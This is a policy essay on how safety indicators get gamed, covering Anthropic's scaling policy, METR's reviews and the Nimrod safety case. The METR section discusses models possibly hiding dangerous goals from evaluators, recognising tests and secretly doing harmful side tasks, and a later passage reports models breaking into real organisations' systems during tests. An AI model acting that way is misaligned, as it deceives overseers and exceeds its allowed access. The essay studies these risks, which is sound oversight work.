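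Even the testing schedule distorted the work. The policy's first version required tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) admits in its record of changes to the policy that it finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

### When tests cannot settle the question

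In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. It had not shown that the risk was high either, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence.

Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models have enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run. Passing does not show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon, although failing would have been good evidence of low risk. Anthropic therefore supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

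If a trial takes nine months and the company releases a new model every three months, the result will apply to a model that is three releases old. The current model might give a lot of help even if the tested one gave little. If the tested model did give a lot, the company has already spent months selling something more capable.

Anthropic responded to the ambiguous result by applying the safeguards as a precaution. This was sensible, and it suggests that the company did not always resolve doubts in its own favour. But it did little to persuade others, and Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry.

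### What the policy achieved

The ASL-3 safeguards included classifiers, systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required results. Other departments then had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run and deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked. A public goal made it easier to get help from people with other priorities.

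Karnofsky is unsure whether this effort was worth it, and he thinks its effect on security was mixed. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems. He worries that they neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks. This is a mild form of the distortion Campbell described, because the standard led staff to focus on whatever seemed most important for meeting it.

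The policy also had some influence outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies introduced their own classifiers against biological weapons.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

ASL-3 was ambitious but achievable. The next level was generally understood to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that the strongest form of such protection was not currently possible. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something with a similar effect.

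Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to judge that safeguards were on track. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and Freund call this pressure a perverse incentive that could give a misleading picture of the risk. They discuss Karnofsky's post, so their account is not independent evidence that the pressure existed.

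Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. He had some motive to emphasise the pressure, because it was one of his reasons for the rewrite, which he had been arguing for for about a year. Still, employees rarely admit that their company's risk assessments were under this kind of pressure, and the incentive is clear from the policy itself.

An assessor in the zone of ambiguity could have given in to this pressure without falsifying a test, by ordering another study or giving slightly more weight to the reassuring results. Either choice would have been easy to defend.

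The precaution of May 2025 is consistent with Karnofsky's account. Anthropic could adopt the ASL-3 safeguards and keep selling the model, whereas crossing the next threshold might have stopped it from releasing anything new. The pressure increases with how much an unwelcome finding would hurt the company, so a company's strictest promises may depend on its least trustworthy assessments.

### What version 3.0 changed

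Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July and keeps the structure introduced in February.

| | Before February 2026 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, subject to an escape clause | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic decides |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Required |
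| Security against state-level attackers | Anthropic's own future commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for future safety levels | A public roadmap of specific, non-binding goals |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic also kept its compliance officer and its channel for staff to report violations anonymously. The Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and they include an argument about the overall risk, somewhat like the safety cases that California requires for self-driving cars. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions. It has also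 arranged some reviews voluntarily.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. A commitment to maintain a safeguard is only useful if someone checks that it works.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the roadmap, and it chose goals that it expected to meet. One of the first was to launch ambitious security research projects. Anthropic had done this by April 2026, and then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records a harder goal, to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October, almost three months early, based on its own comparison. These may be real achievements, but the number of completed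 goals would be a poor measure of safety, because a company can raise that number by choosing easier goals.

### The threshold for automated research

The rewrite removed most of the penalty for crossing a threshold. If that penalty had discouraged Anthropic from declaring one crossed, the company should have become more willing to do so afterwards. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research provides a rough test, although its definition has changed repeatedly:

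| Date | Definition |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: AI can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, or can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the pace of overall AI progress must double, rather than researchers' productivity |
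| July 2026 | Clarified: a constant or slowing pace does not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI |

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in a usable way. AI would also meet the July version if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

For illustration, Anthropic supposes that an ordinary year of progress increases effective computing power ninefold. To double that pace, a single year would have to bring two years of progress, or about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

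In its August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold, but SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident than before. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible.

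METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that factor would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year instead of an 81-fold one, a difference that no existing measure of AI progress could reliably detect. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On November 6 Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded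 from METR's published work that Anthropic now appeared to have crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market launch. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

This fits Karnofsky's account, since Anthropic made the declaration within nine months of removing most of the penalty, and before it was certain. But AI was also speeding up research that year, so the company might have had to make the declaration under any policy. The prospectus also gave Anthropic a reason to err toward disclosure, because investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk. The cautious public wording in August suggests that some reluctance remained after the rewrite.

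Outsiders can't fully check the judgement in either direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions, including unwelcome ones. After the first Risk Report, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

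### Did Anthropic weaken its promises when they began to matter?

Critics have objected to the timing of several changes. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, and two months later released a model with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The article later acknowledged that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website.

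Also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that few people could do this and that such thefts added little to the risks the standard addressed. In 2026, it dropped the pause commitment when its leaders thought models might soon trigger it.

This pattern is consistent with a company loosening its commitments once they become burdensome. It is also consistent with Karnofsky's explanation that people discover the flaws in a rule only when they try to follow it. The direction of the changes is more informative than their timing. Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules on when it must delay a model and tightened those on what it must disclose. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews in April 2026. More disclosure is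 valuable, but it burdens the company much less than a delay does.

Anthropic's main defence is that the problem requires collective action. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Karnofsky adds that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning and prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. But they point out that by the same logic the company should have pushed harder for regulation.

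*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of AI progress. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but on November 30 the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

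A company can therefore hold back products without waiting for its competitors. That weakens the collective-action argument somewhat, though a company gives up less by stopping general releases than by stopping development. Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, whereas the old policy at least stated what had to be in place first.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's promises were never entirely unconditional. Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. The first policy allowed weaker restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level and promised to do more in certain circumstances:

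- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at a similar cost, it will try to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

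Other large developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Each clause is reasonable for the company that writes it, but together the clauses can lower standards across the industry. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and only one wants to release its model without strong safeguards. When it does, the second relaxes its own rules in response, and the third can then cite both to justify doing the same, so all three end up with the weaker safeguards that only one wanted.

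Clauses that raise standards take effect less easily because they require good evidence about what competitors are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its clauses apply. A competitor's weak safeguards may become obvious when somebody misuses its model, but strong ones are hard to verify from outside. A company that would rather not delay can truthfully say it has seen no strong evidence.

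### When the law requires a framework

Under California's SB 53, large developers can no longer simply withdraw their safety frameworks, and they can face penalties for breaking them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have a framework too.

But the company still writes most of the contents. If it can be punished for breaking a promise but not for omitting one, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and describes the RSP as voluntary. This separation could protect the RSP's more ambitious promises from cautious lawyers, or it could leave them without legal force.

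The EU Code goes further, because its signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. As written, this resembles the commitment Anthropic dropped. It could also recreate the incentive Karnofsky described, since a company that finds its model's risks unacceptable would have to stop. A regulator that attaches heavy consequences to such a finding therefore needs someone other than the developer to make it, or at least to check it with full access to the evidence.

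### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit, has scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, with results from 8 to 35 percent. Such detailed scoring can show a company what its framework lacks and make vague promises easier to notice. The scores could also become a target if customers, investors or job applicants start to use them.

That pressure might be strong, judging by Amodei's account of recruitment. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This works best for practices that applicants can see, so a published score could have a similar effect.

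Suppose all 65 criteria counted equally. A company that met 20 of them would score 31 percent. If it added a paragraph to its framework for each of 13 more, it would score 51 percent, even if its engineers did nothing differently. Another company might lose points for being honest if it deleted a promise it never expected to keep. Dropping the pause commitment could have lowered Anthropic's score in the same way, although it also removed a real, if weak, constraint.

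Karnofsky hopes companies will compete on the quality of their Risk Reports and roadmaps instead of the wording of their policies. Scoring the reports and roadmaps would be an improvement, but companies could game that too by writing impressive reports. A scorecard would be harder to game if it gave most weight to what outsiders had checked, such as whether the classifiers worked all year and whether an evaluator who saw the unredacted evidence agreed with the company's conclusion.

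## Safety cases, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble an older kind of document, the safety case, a structured argument for safety that California now requires from self-driving car companies. Campbell's law can still apply to a safety case, even though it doesn't have to contain a score. Between 2001 and 2005, two companies and a British government team produced and approved a safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. It left the aircraft's most dangerous flaw unresolved, and that flaw killed 14 people in 2006.

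### What goes into a safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at programming, and it has to show that beginners could not use the model to break into hospital networks. A very short safety case might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing the model will not enable people without training to break into hospital networks. |
| Argument | An attacker has to find a flaw in the network and then hide from its security software. Beginners can't do either, even with the model's help. |
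| Evidence | Forty untrained volunteers each spent a week trying with the model. None managed either step. |
| Assumptions | The volunteers tried as hard as real attackers would, and attackers can't get help with these steps elsewhere. |
| Known objections | Forty people is a small sample, and the model may have performed below its true ability. |

The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template for AI safety cases that omits this step and goes straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. In the hospital example, the trial would show much less if criminals sold software that could hide an attack.

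Recording objections shows where the case needs more work. If 7 percent of beginners could carry out a break-in with the model's help, a trial of 40 people would still have no successes about 5 percent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 real attackers would produce 70 break-ins. The company could run a larger trial, add safeguards or make a more modest claim.

A real safety case breaks its main claim into many smaller ones, and engineers often draw the result as a diagram. They are supposed to start the safety case while designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

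### Why the method spread after Piper Alpha

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* traces the first legal requirement to 1984 rules on major industrial hazards. Safety cases spread further after July 6, 1988, when gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and the fire killed 167 people. Workers had started a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance.

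Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. He also thought that detailed rules about equipment gave operators too little reason to examine the dangers of their own platforms as a whole. A rule can require fire pumps on every platform, but its writers can't foresee how one platform's pipes, living quarters and maintenance routines might combine to cause a disaster. The operator is much better placed to work this out. Cullen recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

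The weakness of this arrangement is that the operator also has the most to lose from an unfavourable conclusion.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. Fuel had reached a very hot air duct in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not get to. The British government commissioned *The Nimrod Review* (2009) from the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. Its summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and concludes that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

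BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet did the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

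BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

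QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, and later approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully. It then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, part of the same hot-air system had ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

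He judged the safety case to be essentially a paperwork exercise because the people involved assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. They based that assumption on its 30 years of flying. That record was evidence, but the manufacturer had modified the aircraft during those years, its parts had aged, and the Air Force had been flying it more heavily since the late 1990s.

The ministry's support organisation also had a target of cutting its costs by 20 percent in five years. Haddon-Cave found that financial targets had distracted it from safety, much as BP's budget cuts had at Texas City. BAE Systems later accepted responsibility for its own failings and apologised in a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

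### Gaming a document that has no score

In the Nimrod case, the target was a signature approving the safety case. Campbell wrote about quantitative indicators, but official approval works similarly, as a rating with only two values. A company that needs approval to get paid or launch a product may be able to get it by improving the safety case without changing the system.

A safety case can hide weaknesses by describing unfinished work as finished. Haddon-Cave's speech cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's example of a diagram stating that engineers have dealt with all identified hazards. The diagram refers readers to a separate hazard log, which is less clear about whether they have. Length can also hide weaknesses, because a reviewer is less likely to find the weak step in a huge file. Haddon-Cave found that consultants padded safety cases partly to justify their invoices.

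A company can also change the claim. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to claim, on the same evidence, that its models were below the old threshold.

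Campbell's second law applies too. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safer.

All of this is easier when inspectors check only whether the paperwork is complete. At his later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Cullen heard that auditors of railway safety cases followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The Nimrod team made the same mistake a few years later.

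### Confirmation bias and probative blindness

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) examines how regulators decide that a system is safe enough and what evidence they need. Her central objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to show that an aircraft is safe will look for signs of safety, and may miss evidence they would have found if their task were to work out how it could crash. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's.

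The bias may also affect regulators. In the 2014 mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarises Leveson as suggesting that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging the evidence. Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of the bias.

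Safety work can mislead even when everyone doing it is open-minded. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people unwarranted reassurance. An activity has probative value if its result would be different for a dangerous system. Otherwise, it can't reveal the danger, however carefully people carry it out.

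Suppose 10 of every 100 systems are unsafe, and a review approves all 90 safe systems and nine of the unsafe ones. About 9 percent of the 99 approved systems are then unsafe, barely less than the 10 percent before the review. If the review had instead caught nine of the unsafe systems, only one of the 91 approved systems would be unsafe, or about 1 percent. Both reviews might produce reports of the same length. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod work was almost no evidence of safety, because its staff could hardly have noticed a problem in reports they had not read.

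### The defence

Some engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to confirmation bias. In the same mailing-list discussion, Peter Ladkin asks why, if the bias is such a big problem, the engineers who certify civil aircraft don't suffer from it badly. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knows companies that present the same case for the same equipment in both civil aviation and safety-case proceedings, and sees no systematic bias. These replies rest on professional experience, not on a comparison of results. They suggest that other methods have the same problem, but that wouldn't reduce the problem in safety cases.

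Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases because those objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only once the system is finished. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

One remedy is to put counter-arguments into the safety case. For each important claim, the writers state what would make it false, how they looked for it, and what they found. The Nimrod team would then have had to explain why leaking fuel could not reach the hot duct, which it could not have done honestly. This works only for objections somebody thinks of, and writers who want approval may choose weak ones.

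Another remedy is to have independent reviewers challenge the safety case. Kelly warns that reviewers often lack the skills to do this. The Nimrod had a nominally independent adviser, so formal independence is not enough. Reviewers also need time, expertise, access to the evidence and a reason to find faults.

Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them in-house with the people who operate and maintain the equipment. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement welcoming the ministry's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted that it had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, but the military's current manual, the MAA's *MASSC*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on Nimrod. Writing safety cases in-house would do less for AI companies, because they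 already write their own and their problem is self-interest more than ignorance of the system.

### Safety cases for AI models

The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases part of its research programme in 2024. Its researchers have since published templates and sketches for two main kinds of argument. A developer making an "inability" argument claims that its model can't do something dangerous, such as carry out a serious cyberattack. A developer making a "control" argument claims that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to cause it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

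Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the name of the method but leaves out much of its substance. Most AI safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model, and their evidence that it is safe is that testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep a log of hazards from the start, record what they did about each one during training, and state which risks remain and who accepted them.

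A log like this would make it harder to invent a justification just before launch. But AI developers understand far less than engine makers do about how their design choices affect safety. AI safety cases will therefore probably have to rely more on tests for some time, which makes the quality of those tests especially important.

### METR's review of a sabotage case

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage that covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) and an internal Anthropic team whose job is to challenge such assessments reviewed the report. Anthropic published both reviews and said it largely agreed with them.

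A longer report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. It examined eight routes to catastrophe, including deliberately poor safety research and hidden flaws in code, and it relied on four general claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) graded each claim:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
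| Its assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The model's limitations, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR could easily accept that the assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals, but that finding is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them. METR was uncertain about this, partly because Opus 4.6 might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it. If a model can hide its goals, the assessment will find nothing whether or not the model has dangerous ones, which is a clear risk of probative blindness.

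METR had a similar worry about Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do much on its own. The evidence was a small survey of employees, which METR doubted would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions, and some of the answers revealed problems that were not in the report. An automated check had failed to run on 4 percent of training tasks, although staff had then looked at those tasks themselves. Faults in an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out harmful side tasks had probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

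METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record was reasonable evidence for a reviewer to consider, but a company can't use such evidence to justify a release because it doesn't exist until afterwards.

### What later reviews found

In May, METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had again relied on a survey of its staff, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's size, question framing and coarse answer options. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

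In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but found serious weaknesses in the case for it. A regulator who recorded only whether the evaluator agreed would miss those weaknesses, which are the more useful finding. A company can reach the right conclusion through weak reasoning while its models are not very dangerous, but may reach the wrong one if it applies the same reasoning to a more capable model.

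In its safety documentation for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic itself has since raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Safety cases should be revised in this way when new evidence weakens them. But one of these incidents happened in January, so when Anthropic wrote its February reports, it already held relevant evidence that it had not found.

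The terms of a review affect how much outsiders can learn from it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers can trust the review more because it discloses these terms, but a veto could keep an unfavourable review from becoming public. The Next Web noted that the trust overseeing Anthropic had not yet used its power to demand an outside review.

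For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. An evaluator who starts with its own list of dangers can include one that a company left out, and has less reason than the company to conclude that all is well. An independent assessment therefore comes closer to answering Leveson's objection than grading a company's own argument does. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments like it. A company that expects an unfavourable result can decline to take part until a law requires these assessments.

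## How gaming hides failure from regulators

In most of the eight cases so far, nobody could have detected the problem from the indicator alone. Chatbot Arena was the exception, because its operators could rank the model that Meta had actually released. In the other cases, the problem usually came to light through a disaster, an outside investigator or a candid insider.

### Who gamed, and how it came to light

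| Case | Who gamed the indicator, or could have | Did anyone break a rule? | How the gap came to light | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions tests | Engineers and their supervisors | Yes | Researchers tested the cars for another purpose | About eight years from the decision to cheat |
| Texas City's injury rate | Managers whose bonuses partly depended on it | Apparently not in producing the figure | An explosion | Six years after BP took over the refinery |
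| California's disengagement reports | Companies testing self-driving cars | Not proven | Engineers and a competitor pointed out loopholes | The state replaced the reports after about 12 years |
| New York's bias audits | Employers, vendors and auditors | Possibly, but the law allowed most of the weaknesses | Researchers and state auditors checked them | Up to two and a half years |
| Compute thresholds | AI developers | No, since staying below the line is lawful | No documented case | Unknown |
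| Chatbot Arena | Meta and other developers | Disputed | The operators ranked the released model | Weeks |
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | The company's own assessors | None shown | A senior employee described the pressure | More than two years |
| The Nimrod safety case | The manufacturer, the adviser and the ministry's team | Unclear, though the manufacturer kept quiet about unfinished work | A fatal fire, then a public review | Two years from the handover to the fire |

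Only Volkswagen clearly broke the law to get a better figure, so a regulator that looked only for rule-breaking would have missed most of these problems. Google's accidental training run doesn't fit the table, because nobody wanted the model's shortcuts to disappear from its output.

The times in the last column probably understate how long discovery takes, because the table can't include cases where a company gamed an indicator and nobody noticed.

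Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in England's National Health Service (NHS), list four things that may be true when an organisation reports that it has met its targets:

- All is well.
- The organisation does well on what the targets cover but badly on what they leave out, as BP did at Texas City.
- It hits the number but defeats the purpose, as Meta did with a version tuned to please voters.
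- It has missed the target and manipulated the data to hide this, as Volkswagen did.

The regulator sees the same good figure each time, and it rarely knows enough about the organisation's honesty to guess which explanation is most likely. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who volunteer their failures, from "honest triers", who don't volunteer them but don't manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" share the regulator's goals but will game a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. Targets work well only if the first two groups are large and remain so.

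### Why effort moves to what is measured

An accurate indicator can still do harm if it covers only part of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Performance pay makes people work harder in simpler models, but in this one it also determines which tasks they focus on.

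In one example, a homeowner hires a builder and can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. Suppose the job is worthless without any care, the builder can divide attention freely between speed and care, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all of their attention into speed, which makes the job worthless, so the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus.

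The same reasoning applies to a company with 10 units of effort to spend on safety. Some of the effort improves a measured score and the rest goes into work that nobody measures:

true safety = √(measured effort × unmeasured effort)

If the company splits its effort equally, the score is 5 and true safety is √(5 × 5) = 5. If a regulator then rewards the score, the company might put 9 units into the measured work and 1 into the unmeasured work. The score rises to 9, but true safety falls to √(9 × 1) = 3. If the company put all 10 units into the measured work, the score would be perfect and true safety would be zero.

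The problem is how hard the other work is to measure. Measuring the score more precisely would not help, because the score was accurate throughout. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as other activities that compete for the same attention become harder to measure. The case gets stronger if the activities help each other. For example, a developer that keeps detailed logs to count incidents may also find it easier to work out what caused them.

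A regulator can't simply copy the fixed fee, because a fixed fee works only if the company would make a decent effort anyway. Without a target, a company might put one unit of effort into each kind of work, for a true safety of 1. If a target pushes it to put 9 units into the measured work and 1 into the other, true safety triples. The score rises ninefold, so it exaggerates the improvement, but the public is still better off with the gamed target than with none.

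### What a pass is worth after gaming

Suppose a regulator tests 100 AI systems, 20 of which are unsafe. The test passes 90 percent of the safe systems and 10 percent of the unsafe ones, so the regulator approves 72 safe systems and two unsafe ones. An approved system has a 2.7 percent chance of being unsafe (2 out of 74).

Developers then learn how to get unsafe systems through the test, and 80 percent of those systems pass. The regulator still approves 72 safe systems but now approves 16 unsafe ones, so the chance that an approved system is unsafe rises to 18 percent (16 out of 88). It would have been 20 percent if the regulator had approved everything without a test.

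Gaming also makes a failed test weaker evidence that a system is unsafe. Before the gaming, 18 of the 26 systems that failed were unsafe (69 percent). Afterwards, 4 of the 12 that failed were unsafe (33 percent).

Information theory measures this loss in bits. Before any test, the regulator's uncertainty about whether a system is safe is 0.72 bits. The honest test halves that to 0.36 on average, while the gamed test leaves it at 0.71, so gaming removes almost all the information the regulator could have gained from the test.

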